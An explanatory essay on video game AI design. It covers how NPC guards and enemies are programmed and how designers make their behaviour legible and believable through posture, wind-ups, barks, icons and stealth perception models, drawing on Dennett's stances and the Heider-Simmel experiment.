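# What video game AI design teaches about legible and believable agent behavior

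## What is game AI for, and what does it mean to see a mind in a game character?

Game developers use "game AI" to mean the programs that control characters and opponents in a video game, such as the guard who walks a castle wall, the ghost that chases Pac-Man, or the unseen general who commands the other army in a strategy game. A character controlled by a program rather than a person is a non-player character, or NPC. Players talk about NPCs much as they talk about people, saying "the guard saw me," "he thinks I'm behind the crates," or "he's scared." The program is often small enough to sketch on one sheet of paper, and designers have spent decades learning which movements, sounds and pauses lead players to talk this way. Their work bears on what people can correctly conclude about a system from watching how it behaves, a question that now also comes up about chatbots and software agents.

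### Programs that serve the player

*What is Game AI?* (Dill, 2013) distinguishes game AI from academic AI. Dill uses "academic AI" for work based on a common definition of an intelligent agent, a system that perceives its surroundings and acts to "maximize its chances of success". He argues that game AI aims instead to give the player a particular experience, such as excitement, dread or a feeling of power. He compares it to animated film, where audiences believe in Wile E. Coyote even though he seldom does anything that improves his chances of success.

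The 1994 strategy game Warcraft shows how far apart the two goals can be. According to Dill, who checked the story with Bob Fitch, who led AI work on strategy games at the studio Blizzard, the program waited a fixed time, then created enemy soldiers just beyond what the player could see. It kept creating them until the player's defenses had nearly given way, then stopped. This is an absurd way to try to win, but it works very well for giving every player, good or bad, a narrow victory, provided the player never finds out.

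*Artificial Intelligence and Games* (Yannakakis and Togelius, 2025) sorts game-playing programs by whether they play to win or to create an experience, and by whether they take the role of a player or a non-player. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, plays to win as a player. Ellie, the companion in The Last of Us, and the Elites, alien soldiers in the Halo series, are non-player characters meant to create an experience. A good companion has to make sense to the player, while AlphaGo can beat people who don't understand it.

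For Dill, an NPC succeeds whenever the player thinks about it and responds to it as if it were real, however simple the algorithm. A cleverer program can therefore do worse, because it may choose an action that is sensible given its calculations but looks random or wrong to a player who can't see them. Players also suspect a bug when an NPC changes its mind, even though people do so all the time. The game Creatures showed a "puzzled" icon whenever a creature changed its mind, so that the switch would look deliberate. But as long as the behavior is roughly reasonable, Dill writes, players invent explanations for it that are far more complex than anything in the code. Reviewers of Kohan 2, a strategy game he worked on, praised intelligent behaviors that were really side effects of shortcuts. This is a developer's anecdote about one game, but it is plausible given what a typical NPC program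 contains.

### A guard with three states

In a chapter of Rabin's collection *Game AI Pro 360*, Michael Dawe and four other game programmers describe the finite state machine as the most common way to program an NPC's behavior. The programmer divides the behavior into states, each for one kind of activity, and only one state is active at a time. Each transition from one state to another has a condition. Many times a second, the program checks the transitions out of the active state in order and takes the first whose condition is met. If none is met, the character continues what it was doing.

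Their example is a castle guard who patrols, investigates noises, attacks enemies and flees when badly hurt. Here is a smaller guard of the same kind, with invented numbers:

| Active state | Condition, in order of checking | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Patrol | Player is in view | Attack |
| Patrol | Noise within 15 meters | Search |
| Search | Player is in view | Attack |
| Search | Ten seconds have passed | Patrol |
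| Attack | Player out of view for three seconds | Search |

In Patrol the guard walks a fixed route. In Search he walks to the spot where the program last detected the player or a noise, and turns his head from side to side. In Attack he shoots.

Suppose the player knocks over a bottle behind some crates. The guard stops, walks to the crates and looks around, then goes back to his route ten seconds later. Next the player steps into the open, the guard opens fire, and the player ducks behind a wall. After three seconds the guard walks over to the wall to check. If the player has slipped away, the guard returns to his route after ten more seconds, at the same pace as before. The program never records that there is an intruder in the castle. The machine has only an active state, a location and a timer, so once Patrol is active again, the earlier fight has no effect on what the guard does.

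### Three ways to predict the guard

In *Intentional Systems*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1971) described three strategies, which he called stances, that someone playing against a chess computer might use to predict its next move. Each can also be used to predict what the guard will do.

The physical stance means predicting what a thing will do from its physical condition and the laws of nature. For the guard, that would mean tracing the currents through the game console until the picture on the screen changes. Dennett thought this was possible in principle for a chess computer but hopeless in practice. People mostly use the physical stance for breakdowns. For example, the guard will vanish if somebody unplugs the console, and the table above wouldn't help anyone predict that.

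Taking the design stance means predicting a thing's behavior by assuming that it works as its makers designed it to. A programmer who has the table can predict that the guard will leave the crates after ten seconds without knowing anything about the chip. The prediction fails if a part malfunctions, for instance if the timer never runs out.

The intentional stance also assumes that the system is rational. The predictor ascribes information and goals to the system and works out the most sensible action given both. A player crouching behind the crates has no table, so she reasons that the guard heard the bottle, believes someone is there and wants to catch them, and will therefore come and look. Her prediction is correct, and she reaches it faster than she could by reading code.

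According to Dennett, this third kind of prediction depends on good design, so it fails wherever the design falls short of what a rational agent would do. A rational guard who had just exchanged fire with an intruder would raise the alarm, but this guard strolls back to his route, and only the design stance predicts that correctly. Dennett also observed that after such a failure, people tend to revise what they suppose the system knows before they doubt that it is rational. They might suppose, for example, that the guard didn't hear or see something. A player who watches him wander off can decide that he thinks the intruder has fled. She has then explained his behavior with a belief that has no counterpart in the program, which is very close to what Dill says players do.

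Doubts about whether the guard really believes anything resemble doubts about the chess computer, which Dennett called misplaced because his definition claims only that one can explain and predict the system by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. He thought the choice of stance was practical, and that one person could switch freely between the intentional stance when playing against the machine, the design stance when redesigning it, and the physical stance when repairing it. But the best chess programs of 1971 had become too complex for even their designers to predict from the design, whereas the guard has five rules, and the player treats him as a rational agent only because she has not seen them. This leaves open whether the intentional stance is justified for something so simple.

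### What people saw in two triangles and a disc

People take the intentional stance even toward things much simpler than a guard. The classic evidence comes from *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior* (Heider and Simmel, 1944). The two psychologists cut a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc out of cardboard, laid them on a glass plate, and photographed them frame by frame, moving them slightly between exposures. In the resulting film of about two and a half minutes, the three shapes move around a rectangle with a flap that opens like a door.

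They showed it twice to 34 undergraduate women and asked them to write down what happened. One described it almost entirely in geometrical terms, though she called the large triangle "he" near the end. The other 33 described living beings, nearly always people (two saw birds), and 19 of them told a connected story. In a typical story, a man arrives to meet a girl, who turns up with another man. The men fight, and the girl hides in the room. The first man corners her there, the second lets her out, and the first smashes the place up in a rage.

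A second group of 36 viewers were told to treat the shapes as persons, so their answers are useful evidence of how much viewers agree, but not of whether they see persons without being told to. When asked what kind of person the large triangle was, 35 of the 36 used words such as aggressive, mean or bully. Thirty-three said the disc went into the house for protection or to get away from the fight. Half explained the fight as two men fighting over a woman.

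Heider and Simmel then showed the film backward to 44 more women, with similar instructions. All but two still saw human actions, but they no longer agreed on who the characters were or what they were doing. One viewer described a man struggling with Fate and Evil, another a prisoner and his executioner, and a third a couple quarreling over their child.

Their explanation was the timing of the movements. In the forward film, the large triangle rushes at the small one and stops on contact, and at that moment the small one moves off in the same direction, so viewers see a blow. In reverse, the order flips and viewers see the small triangle strike the large one. When two shapes move in single file without touching, the movement alone does not show whether the rear one is chasing or the front one is leading, so viewers choose the interpretation that fits the rest of the story.

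The experiment has limits. All the viewers were women students, and the film's makers had arranged the motion as a sequence of fights, chases and escapes. According to *Attributing Social Meaning to Animated Shapes*, many later researchers used the same black-and-white film, so a long line of work depends on one piece of animation. The experiment is good evidence that people see intentions in shapes without a face or body, but not that they would see them in any kind of motion.

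In *Breathing life into non-player characters*, the psychologist Florent Levillain (2016) applied this research to games and tried to identify which motions make an object seem alive or intentional. In his account, an object looks alive when it starts moving or changes course without an outside push, but holds each course long enough to seem in control. It looks intentional when its movements depend on events at a distance, as when a companion turns her head toward a danger. Timing also matters, since a delay of 50 milliseconds between one object's arrival and another's departure is enough to destroy the impression that the first pushed the second.

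### Behavior that players can read

If so much of the mind in an NPC comes from the person watching, it makes sense to include that person in the definition of game AI, as Mateas (2003) does in *Expressive AI*. For him, game AI is about behavior that a player can read as coming from "an intelligence with its own desires" and that seems to respond to what the player's actions mean. He links this idea to Dennett's intentional stance.

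The definition excludes some things a programmer might count as game AI. Simulated water can be complex, and it reacts when the player jumps in, but players can understand it without crediting it with motives, so Mateas classes it as game physics. He does the same with the invaders of Space Invaders, which look like creatures but march mechanically and seem to fire at random, so a psychological reading adds nothing. The ghosts in Pac-Man qualify. Toru Iwatani, the game's designer, explained in an interview that the red ghost chases Pac-Man directly, a second aims for a point a few dots ahead of Pac-Man's mouth, and the others move more at random. All of them alternate between attacking and dispersing. Mateas collected players' accounts of the ghosts and found that the players agreed about the red ghost but about little else. For example, one wrote that the pink ghost moves at random, and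 another wrote that it sets up ambushes.

Mateas counts that disagreement as a success, because behavior that supports several readings gives the ghosts an inner life. Other designers would worry about it. In *Handling Complexity in the Halo 2 AI*, Isla (2005) wanted what he called transparency, meaning that an untrained observer should be able to make reasonable guesses about a character's internal state, and to explain and predict its actions. An earlier talk on Halo, *They're Random, Baby!*, identifies the obstacle as hidden state, a variable that changes what a character does but that the player cannot see. Isla also wanted players to believe they were fighting a living creature, so the two aims can go together. But they are separate aims, and neither ensures that the player's reading is true of the program.

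Behavior is **legible** when an observer can tell from it what the agent is doing or about to do, and why. The Koopas, turtle-like enemies in Super Mario, are perfectly legible but barely believable. They walk straight ahead until they hit an obstacle and then turn around. A new player understands them within seconds, and Levillain calls the result dull and predictable.

**Believable** behavior leads an observer to treat an agent as a character with a mind, whether or not it has one. The term comes from the arts, and Bates (1994), in *The Role of Emotion in Believable Agents*, warned that it does not mean honest or reliable. A believable character gives the illusion of life. The Pac-Man ghosts give this illusion, but players cannot agree on what most of them are trying to do, so they are believable but only partly legible.

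A signal is **faithful** if the internal state it suggests actually produces it, so that the signal changes when the state changes. Dawe and his coauthors have their castle guard shout "There he is, get him!" in code that runs when he enters the Attack state, so he shouts only if he enters that state. A faithful signal need not be legible. A programmer testing the guard might have the game print a 2 above his head whenever Search is active, and a stranger would not know what the number meant.

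Whether a signal is faithful also depends on what the observer takes it to mean. Ashley, a companion in Resident Evil 4, hides when enemies are around. Levillain points out that this looks rational, but that a script triggers it. Her hiding faithfully signals that enemies are near, but it also gives the believable and false impression that she has weighed her options and chosen the safest.

A program's reasoning does not guarantee that people will see a mind in its characters. *Three Play Effects* (Wardrip-Fruin, 2007) describes Tale-Spin, a 1976 story generator in which a bear asks a bird where to find honey. Before the bird answers, the program works through what would follow if the bear believed various things, finds no outcome that leaves the bird better or worse off, and has him lie because of his personality. None of this reasoning appears in the printed story. Literary critics, who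 saw only the output, came close to ridiculing the program. Wardrip-Fruin contrasts it with Eliza, a 1960s chatbot that turned users' own sentences back into questions and at first convinced many of them that it understood English.

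## How do designers show what a character is about to do?

Tale-Spin computed why its bird should lie but printed none of that reasoning. In an action game, the same omission causes trouble sooner, because a player who can't tell that an enemy is about to swing an ax won't dodge. Designers have several ways to let the player see or hear the program's state. Each has its own weaknesses, and players can miss even signals that seem obvious.

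### What Bungie threw out

In their 2002 talk *The Illusion of Intelligence*, Butcher and Griesemer discussed the enemies in Halo, Bungie's science-fiction shooter. They wanted the enemies' behavior to be intelligible but also unpredictable. Their slides list hidden states and randomness among the ideas they discarded.

Bungie objected to hidden states because when players don't understand why an enemy did something, it seems much less smart and its behavior is harder to learn. Suppose each enemy had a courage score that fell whenever a friend died nearby, and ran once the score dropped below 20. Two identical-looking enemies standing side by side could then do opposite things, and nothing on the screen would explain the difference. Bungie replaced what the slides call a "fuzzy" emotion system with plain cause and effect. A character responds when it discovers the player, comes under fire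 or sees a friend die. The designers gave each decision its own animation and dialogue.

Players can't tell a random choice from a hidden variable, because either way the same situation leads to different behavior for no visible reason. Sturtevant's *Video Game AI*, a university lecture that goes through the Halo talk, says Bungie found random enemies too unpredictable, so the designers tried to let the human player supply the randomness. If an enemy always dives away from a grenade, the fight still differs each time because the player never throws it from quite the same spot.

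In the interview *Saved Films/AI Behavior*, Max Dyckhoff explained that Bungie used random numbers for very few choices in Halo 3, mostly big changes of state. When the player shoots the armor off a Brute, a large alien soldier, chance helps determine whether he goes berserk and charges. Once berserk, he reliably hits a player who comes within a certain distance. This seems a sensible place for randomness, because the player can see the result and knows what to expect afterward.

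### Posture and gaze

A character's posture can show which state its program is in. Isla wanted each mode of behavior in Halo 2 to have its own style of movement, such as sneaking during a search or flailing while fleeing in panic. The castle guard would need a different posture for each of his three states.

Gaze shows only which object the program is treating as important. Halo's program kept a separate record of what each character had perceived, and used it to steer heads and weapons. Characters turned toward newcomers, watched friends walk past, investigated dead bodies and spun around to follow a player who opened fire. This lifelike behavior was easy to produce, and it was a largely accurate guide to what the characters were acting on. Their decisions drew on the same record, so an enemy who kept aiming at an empty doorway really had lost track of the player.

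Both signals are easy to miss. The blog tutorial *combat design in video games* (2021) warns that in the heat of a fight, players will never see that an enemy has slightly changed its stance. The state itself can also change too often, a problem Isla calls dithering. If the program switches between attacking and fleeing several times a second, a posture that follows every switch will be accurate but look like a malfunction.

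### The wind-up before an attack

A telegraph is a visible or audible warning that a character gives before it acts, such as drawing back an arm before a punch. Hand-drawn animation used the technique long before video games did, and animators call it anticipation. Before the main action, a figure makes a preparatory movement, often in the opposite direction, such as crouching before a jump or leaning back before a sprint. A real body has to shift its weight before any big movement, so a drawn figure that skips this step looks weightless. Anticipation also directs the audience's attention. A punch may last only a few drawings, and anyone looking at the wrong part of the screen would miss it, so the animator draws the fist back first to get people looking at the right place in time.

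A player has to respond to a punch that a film audience only has to see. *combat design in video games* divides every enemy attack into anticipation, the attack itself and recovery, when the player can hit back. According to the paper, each anticipation should look drastically different from the enemy's others and hint at what follows, so that new players can start reacting correctly, even if too slowly. Its model is Cuphead, a game drawn in the exaggerated style of 1930s cartoons.

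An enemy's wind-up shows that the program has already chosen an attack. Signals and Light's *What IS an enemy attack?*, an essay by a designer of big-budget action games, describes the sequence. The program finds a target, checks that this enemy may attack, selects an attack, moves the enemy into range and only then starts the animation, which begins with the wind-up. Because the wind-up is the first part of the attack, it is almost bound to reflect the program's choice accurately. The enemy could strike at once, but the designer adds the wind-up for the player's benefit.

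Designers can let a computer-controlled enemy telegraph every attack, a big concession to the player, because nobody minds if the enemy loses. Critpoints' *Melee Attacks in PVP Must Be Fast!* (2026) argues that if human opponents could see and answer every attack in time, the best option would be to wait for the other person to move, and the match would end in stalemate. Human players therefore need attacks that opponents can't react to, or ways to trap them.

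For *Enemy design and enemy AI for melee combat systems*, Vossen (2015) interviewed combat designers and compared nine action games. All nine had some kind of "tell" that an enemy was about to attack, and Vossen gives fairness as the main reason. The clearest were in DmC: Devil May Cry, whose makers wanted players to be able to dodge every attack. An enemy takes up a preparatory pose, his weapon glints with a sound effect, and he makes a second small preparation just before he swings. The only tell in Ninja Gaiden 2 is that an enemy moves toward the player, which is hard to notice when enemies are constantly running around.

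A wind-up can also be too lively. In Nioh, a demon heaves a huge ax around his body before he swings it, and *combat design in video games* points out that the heave itself almost looks like an attack. To make the difference clear, the game draws a bright trail behind the weapon only while it can do harm. *Signals and Light* notes that an attacker may also keep turning toward the target during the wind-up and the blow, so a player who has correctly read the attack may still misjudge where it will land. When Hornet, an early boss in Hollow Knight, dives at the player, her landing point is easier to predict because the game fixes it as the dive begins.

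### How long must a wind-up last?

According to *combat design in video games*, the length of the anticipation should be the sum of the player's reaction time, the time her defensive move needs to take effect, and a buffer that sets the difficulty. Its rule of thumb for reaction time is 0.25 seconds.

A hypothetical ogre has two attacks, an overhead chop that the player must roll away from and a low sweep that she must jump over. He starts to raise his ax for the chop.

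| Step | Time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The player notices the wind-up | 0.25 s | Rule of thumb |
| She chooses between rolling and jumping | 0.10 s | Assumed |
| The game responds to the button | 0.10 s | Assumed |
| Her character rolls clear of the ax | 0.15 s | Assumed |
| **Total** | **0.60 s** | |

The shortest fair wind-up is then 0.6 seconds, or 36 frames in a game that shows 60 images a second. A player with typical reactions who makes no mistake gets clear just as the ax comes down. *You had me at 'AAAAHHH'* (Ocio Barriales, 2020) puts human reaction times generally between 0.2 and 0.4 seconds. A player at the slow end needs 0.75 seconds, so adding a buffer of 0.15 seconds would let her survive too. A designer can cut the buffer to make the ogre more dangerous.

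The player's time to respond starts when she can tell the two attacks apart, not when the ogre starts to move. If the chop and the sweep both open with the same 0.2-second step forward, a 0.75-second wind-up leaves her only 0.55 seconds to respond correctly, which is too short even for the typical player. But any time the ax spends in the air before it reaches her gives her longer to respond.

Designers need to allow time for the player to choose a response, because published reaction times often describe the easiest case. *On Reaction Times*, a guide to the fighting game Killer Instinct, gives an average of about 0.265 seconds for someone waiting for one known signal with only one button to press. A player facing an enemy with six attacks needs longer, because they also have to recognize the attack and choose how to respond.

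Wind-ups in real games are about this long or shorter. *combat design in video games* puts the wind-up of Hornet's dash at half a second, just enough to notice it and jump, and the wind-up of her weapon throw at about two-thirds of a second. Critpoints' *Which Should be Faster?* (2017) sets a lower minimum of 20 frames at 60 frames a second, or a third of a second, and allows about 16 frames when the player knows to expect the attack. With a reaction time of 0.25 seconds, 20 frames leave less than a tenth of a second for everything else. That could be enough for a player who already knows the enemy and has a defense that takes effect almost at once, but the player facing the ogre would be hit.

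Practice also changes how long an attack's wind-up needs to be. *Combat System Design for Action Games* (Sun and Zagal, 2026) describes games such as Dark Souls in which players learn recurring attack patterns until they can process them almost automatically. Players then need less time to choose a response, so a wind-up that was too short at first may feel generous by the tenth encounter. Robotics researchers have a formula for how early a movement reveals its goal, but combat designers still tune wind-ups by watching people play.

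### Barks

Posture can show that a guard is searching, but not what he is searching for or what alerted him. To convey that, designers use barks, short lines that characters shout unprompted. According to Dill, lines such as "Grenade!" and "I'm hit!" are really for the player, since the other characters get their information through messages in the code.

In a 2012 talk, Elan Ruskin, a programmer at the studio Valve, called barks a critical mechanic in stealth games, where players spend much of their time tracking what the guards know and plan to do. His best example was the TYGER guards in Batman: Arkham City, who shout "Target has been sighted!" and "Converging on last known location!" The castle guard could shout the first line when he switches into Attack and the second when he switches into Search, so the player also learns where he is about to look.

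Words aren't always necessary. Bungie made alien speech for Halo by reversing recordings of English, and players could still hear the mood.

A bark usually marks an event, so a player who misses it may not get another chance to hear it. Silence also doesn't mean that nothing has happened. Butcher and Griesemer's slides list 5,147 recorded lines for 12 speaking characters, but the characters' decisions and perceptions gave them hundreds of occasions to speak every second. The program had to filter these by priority, context, uniqueness and relevance, and most never became speech. Barks can also suggest events that never happened, as some of the soldiers' lines did in the shooter F.E.A.R.

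### Icons, and characters that think too hard

Some games put a symbol over the character's head. In Arkham City, an icon flashes above an enemy who is about to attack, and Vossen considers it hard to miss. The Sims and Zoo Tycoon use icons to show their characters' internal states. An icon can show something that no posture naturally expresses, and players don't have to spot a raised elbow in a crowd. But players have to learn what the symbol means, and it looks unrealistic. Ocio Barriales writes that players of big-budget games now expect to get this information from how characters move and behave.

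Icons are most useful when the program's reasons are complicated, which is also when Dill's warning about an AI that "thinks too hard" applies. A soldier's program might weigh his ammunition, his health and the distance to supplies. He leaves excellent cover and sprints across open ground because he has three bullets left and there is a full crate 12 meters away. The choice is sensible, but the player can't see the bullet count or how the program weighed it, so he seems to have run into her line of fire for no reason. Adding more factors would improve his choices but make them look even more random. The designer can simplify the program so that it does only what a player would expect, or have him shout "I'm out!" before he runs to reveal the deciding factor.

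A change of mind is harder to show. Suppose a soldier running from cover to a crate turns back halfway because the program now ranks the cover above the crate. The player can't see the rankings, so she sees only a man who runs out and runs back. Creatures, a game in which players raise artificial animals, had a "puzzled" icon meant for such cases. It showed that the switch was deliberate but didn't explain the reason for it.

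Bungie had a similar rule for Halo that players should at least notice when a character had made a decision, even if the animation couldn't convey what it had decided. Dill mentions no test of how players interpreted the icon in Creatures. If the icon appeared whenever the behavior switched, it accurately signaled the switch, but a player who concluded that the creature felt puzzled was inferring much more than the icon showed.

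### Character types and the Grunts' panic

Players can also predict what a character will do from its type. In Halo, each alien species has a fixed temperament. The small Grunts are cowards who hide when someone aims at them, while the tall Elites are aggressive and rarely hide unless the player does. Isla explains that Grunts in Halo 2 had an unusually large number of rules for retreating, so a player who thinks of them as cowardly is right about how they were programmed. These exaggerated temperaments also make new behavior easier to interpret, because a player who sees a Grunt do something unfamiliar can start by assuming it is frightened.

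Enemy types fail when players don't learn what sets them apart. Vossen describes enemies that have a particular weakness but that players can also beat by ordinary means. A player who never discovers the weakness may spend far too long attacking and find the fight dull. In DmC, only certain weapons can hurt the Frost Knights, and the game avoids this problem by making every other weapon visibly bounce off them.

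In Halo, the Grunts run away when their leader, an Elite, dies. Players can use this as a tactic only if they know about it, and at first nobody in Bungie's playtests noticed that the Grunts were running because their leader had died. Bungie ran these tests with groups of 25 to 35 people who had never played the game and weren't devoted gamers. They played for an hour while the designers watched, then filled out a survey that included how intelligent the enemies seemed.

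So the designers kept adding cues. In the account that Sturtevant quotes from the talk, by the time the game shipped, every Grunt ran away whenever an Elite was killed, waving its hands above its head and screaming in terror. Half the time, one of them yelled "Leader Dead, Run Away!" The designers still guessed that less than a third of players had connected the Elite's death with the Grunts running away.

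The figure is a guess, but it came from people who had watched many newcomers play, and it fits how hard it is to tell why the Grunts are running. A player could hardly miss an alien screaming with its arms in the air. But the Elite's death and the Grunts' flight are separate events, she is under fire during both, and Grunts are timid anyway, so they could be running for another reason. The shouted line helps only if she hears it over the gunfire and knows which of the dead aliens was the leader.

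When every Grunt ran every time its leader died, players at least had a regular pattern to learn. The sequels made it less regular. In Halo 2, according to Isla, a leader's death gives a character an option to flee that lasts a second or two. The program checks whether another leader is nearby, and more important behavior takes precedence, so a character already climbing into a vehicle doesn't jump out to run away. In Halo 3, according to Dyckhoff, a leaderless Grunt may flee or make a suicidal rush at the player. The program limits how many Grunts can rush at once, which he remembered as one on normal difficulty and three on the hardest setting. These rules make fights more sensible and varied, but each also means that a Grunt sometimes doesn't run when its leader dies, for reasons the player can't see.

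### Taking turns

Two attacks with fair wind-ups can be unfair when they overlap. Suppose each ogre's chop has a wind-up of 0.75 seconds, the second ogre starts 0.3 seconds after the first, and a roll takes 0.6 seconds. If the player starts to roll 0.45 seconds after the first ogre moves, she finishes at 1.05 seconds, exactly when the second ax lands. Even if she read both attacks perfectly, she gets hit unless her roll happened to carry her out of reach of both.

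Most action games therefore make enemies take turns. In the games that Vossen studied, the player usually faces an attack every two or three seconds, and enemies avoid attacking at the same moment or from off screen, where she can't see a tell. Signals and Light explains the usual mechanism, called attack tickets. The player's character has a fixed number of slots, say five, and an enemy must fill some of them before attacking. Five enemies could each make a light attack that takes one slot, or a single enemy could make a heavy attack that takes all five. When an attack ends, its slots open up again. Enemies that are still waiting keep requesting slots and move around in the meantime.

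A limit of this kind keeps the other signals readable by reducing how many the player has to read at once, but it doesn't show her anything about an enemy's state. Designers also try to hide the limit itself. Waiting enemies circle, taunt the player or cheer the others on, so that they seem to be taking part in the fight. When one of them circles with his sword raised, the player can see that he isn't attacking yet, but she may wrongly think he is looking for an opening, when the program hasn't given him a ticket to attack.

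If enemies are too patient, players start to notice that they are taking turns. Tuts+'s *Battle Circle AI* contrasts "cinematic" fights, such as those in Batman: Arkham Asylum, where enemies wait their turn and give plenty of warning, with "dangerous" ones like those in Dark Souls, where enemies freely mob the player. Some games compromise. Aztez lets several enemies attack at once, but never with two attacks from the same category, and each category strikes a different area. Dead Island 2 lets zombies hit the player from outside her field of view, but those hits do less damage.

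### When signals become mechanical

Players learn a signal through repetition, but repetition also makes characters look like machines. Ocio Barriales describes a guard who spots the player and shouts "BY THE WELL." The first time, the player is impressed that the guard named the place. Then she hides, comes out at the same spot, and hears the same line again and again. Specific lines are more memorable, so their repetition annoys her sooner. Ocio Barriales suggests a cooldown, a period after a line plays during which the program can't choose it again. Until the cooldown ends, the guard uses a blander line, such as "OVER THERE," which she is less likely to remember.

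If two guards hear a gunshot and flinch with the same animation on the same frame, the player notices that they are running the same program. Designers can record more animations, have one guard flinch while the other runs, or limit how many characters react at the same time. The easiest remedy is to give each guard a slightly different random delay, like real people's reaction times. Unlike the randomness that Bungie discarded, this delay doesn't change what either guard does.

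Ruskin's system at Valve varies what characters say by giving them a memory. Whenever a character might speak, the program gathers facts about the situation, such as the current map, who is nearby and what the character is looking at. It then finds the best match in a database of rules written by the game's writers and plays the line attached to that rule. A rule can also store a new fact. In one prototype, a robot that saw a barrel made a remark and recorded that it had seen one, so the next barrel matched a different rule with a different remark. Valve needed this variety for Left 4 Dead, a zombie game that people play through many times. The series has more than ten thousand recorded lines.

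Ocio Barriales says that any such variation must keep the kind and intensity of a reaction the same, because players, especially of stealth games, depend on predictable responses. That leaves more room to vary barks than wind-ups. A guard can announce an intruder in 20 ways and players will understand them all, but if the ogre had 20 ways to raise his ax for the same chop, players would have to learn to recognize each one before the ax came down.

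## How does a guard notice the player?

The castle guard's program has to check whether he has noticed an intruder before he can announce one. In the table of his states, the conditions for this were "Player is in view" and "Noise within 15 meters." Designers of stealth games, where the player mostly sneaks past guards instead of fighting them, put a great deal of work into conditions like these. A character's perception model is the set of rules that determine whether it has seen or heard something.

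The game stores the player's exact position, and a perception model limits how much of that information the guard can act on. Thompson points out in *The Sensory Systems of Guards in the Game* that smoke and darkness don't block a guard's view unless a programmer adds a rule for them. Martel warns in *Can You See Me Now?* that a guard who detects things he shouldn't, or misses obvious ones, can spoil the player's immersion and even break whole parts of the game.

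### Why a cone isn't enough

In a basic model of sight, a guard sees the player if she passes three checks. She must be close enough, she must be within a certain angle of the direction he is facing, and a straight line from his eyes to her body must not hit a wall. The first two checks define a cone in front of his face, and programmers call the third a raycast.

A vision cone has only one angle, so a cone that is the right width far away is too narrow up close. A 90-degree cone is 2 meters wide at a distance of 1 meter and 60 meters wide at 30 meters. Narrowing it to 30 degrees reduces the far end to a more sensible 16 meters, but the near end is then only about half a meter wide, so the player can stand right beside the guard without being seen. In *AI Follies*, Young writes that a guard who spots a motionless player out of the corner of his eye at 50 meters seems like "a rotten cheater,"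 while one who sees only a 90-degree cone seems like a moron. Players often forgive the second guard, since their own screen shows them only about 90 degrees of the world.

Blendo Games' *Skin Deep* (2025), a developer's account of a comic stealth game about space pirates, describes the same problem. The team started with a big vision cone and found that every change to the angle affected both ends. They replaced it with a long box, tapered near the pirate's head so that players could sneak up on him. But the box tilted with his head, so a pirate who was looking up or down could miss a player standing right in front of him. The pirates' vision seemed broken, even though the box pointed exactly where they were looking. The team fixed this by adding a half-circle that always faces forward.

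Blendo Games took parts of this approach from a talk by Martin Walsh, who worked on the guards in Splinter Cell: Blacklist, a 2013 spy game from Ubisoft. According to GMTK, a video series on game design, those guards have a vision cone ahead of them, a much wider box for peripheral vision, and a small area behind them that imitates the feeling that someone is there. To handle partial cover, the game casts rays to eight points on the body of Sam Fisher, the player's character. A guard can spot him only if enough of those points are unobstructed.

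Thief: The Dark Project gave each guard several view cones in 1998. Tom Leonard, its lead programmer, put the cones in a fixed order, each with its own length and sensitivity. The program used only the first cone that contained the player and treated every position inside it alike, which made the guards easier to tune. One cone could point backward and respond mainly to movement, so that a guard could notice a player following too closely.

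### Noises and smells

The simplest rule for hearing gives each noise a radius, larger for louder noises, and sends any guard inside it to investigate. This rule ignores walls, though players expect walls to muffle sound. Suppose the player drops a bottle, whose noise has a 15-meter radius, 4 meters from the castle guard but on the other side of a thick wall. The guard hears it, even though he would have to walk 20 meters to reach it through the nearest door. GMTK describes the usual solution, which is to measure the distance along the route a character would have to walk. The bottle is then out of range, and the guard continues his patrol.

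A guard who hears something shouldn't know too much about it. Thompson advises having him walk to somewhere near the sound rather than to its exact source.

Skin Deep turns every disturbance into an "interest point", a location that pirates can notice and go to. Each has a priority from 0 to 10. A flushing toilet gets a 0, and a gunshot ranks above a falling teapot. If the player climbs into a trash chute, she comes out smelly and leaves a new interest point every second, each lasting eight seconds. Pirates who walk from one point to the next look as if they are tracking her by scent, although the program treats the smell as a sound that can pass through closed doors.

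Some of the game's rules are meant to make the pirates less responsive. A pirate waits a second before switching to a new interest point, and he ignores a second explosion in the same place as the first. Blendo Games found that without these limits, the pirates' attention jumped around too fast for players to follow. When several pirates notice the same thing, only the nearest goes to look while the others keep watch, because a whole crew crowding around one teapot looked odd.

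### A value that fills up

If a guard attacked the instant the player touched the edge of his vision, she would have no warning, and usually no way of knowing where the edge was. Many stealth games therefore give the guard a detection value that rises while she is in view and falls when she isn't. According to GMTK, it may rise more slowly when she is far away, in dim light, crouching, keeping still or only in his peripheral vision.

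Here is how it might work for the castle guard, again with invented numbers. The value runs from 0 to 100. At 40 he becomes suspicious and switches to Search, and at 100 he recognizes the player and switches to Attack. While she is in view, the number of points added each second is:

100 × distance factor × light factor

The distance factor is 1 up to 5 meters, then falls evenly to 0 at 25 meters, so it is 0.5 at 15 meters. The light factor is 1 in lamplight and 0.25 in shadow.

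| Player's position | Points per second | Suspicious after | Attacks after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 meters, lamplight | 100 | 0.4 s | 1 s |
| 5 meters, shadow | 25 | 1.6 s | 4 s |
| 15 meters, lamplight | 50 | 0.8 s | 2 s |
| 15 meters, shadow | 12.5 | 3.2 s | 8 s |

Suppose the player takes one second to cross a lamplit doorway 15 meters away. After 0.8 seconds the value passes 40, and the guard stops, turns toward her and says, "Who's there?" When she reaches the shadows, the value is 50. He stares for three seconds before coming closer, and the value keeps rising at the slower rate. After two seconds in the shadows it has reached 75, and she ducks behind a crate with less than two seconds to spare. The value then drains at 15 points a second and is back to 0 in five seconds. But the guard is already in Search, so he still walks over to where he lost sight of her and may find her if she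 hasn't moved.

The thresholds divide the guard's behavior into alert stages. According to Critpoints' *Stealth Game Spotting Deconstruction* (2015), a guard in the first Metal Gear Solid investigates when he hears something, raises the alarm if he sees the player, and otherwise returns to his route. He also follows footprints in the snow. A guard's alert stage can in turn change what he perceives. In Skin Deep, a pirate's blind spot shrinks once a fight begins, so escaping him is harder than sneaking up on him was.

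Leonard similarly wanted Thief to have a wider gray area between safety and danger than action games usually had. A guard's awareness went through a few distinct levels, based on how certain he was that someone was there, where they were and who it was. GMTK quotes Leonard as wanting to keep players "on the cusp" of being found.

Thief measured how well lit the player was by the light on the floor near her. Players could predict how safe they were by looking at the floor, but the rule ignored what was behind them. When Young crouched in a doorway, the guards did not see the dark figure outlined against a bright room, though a person would have.

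### Showing the player what guards can see

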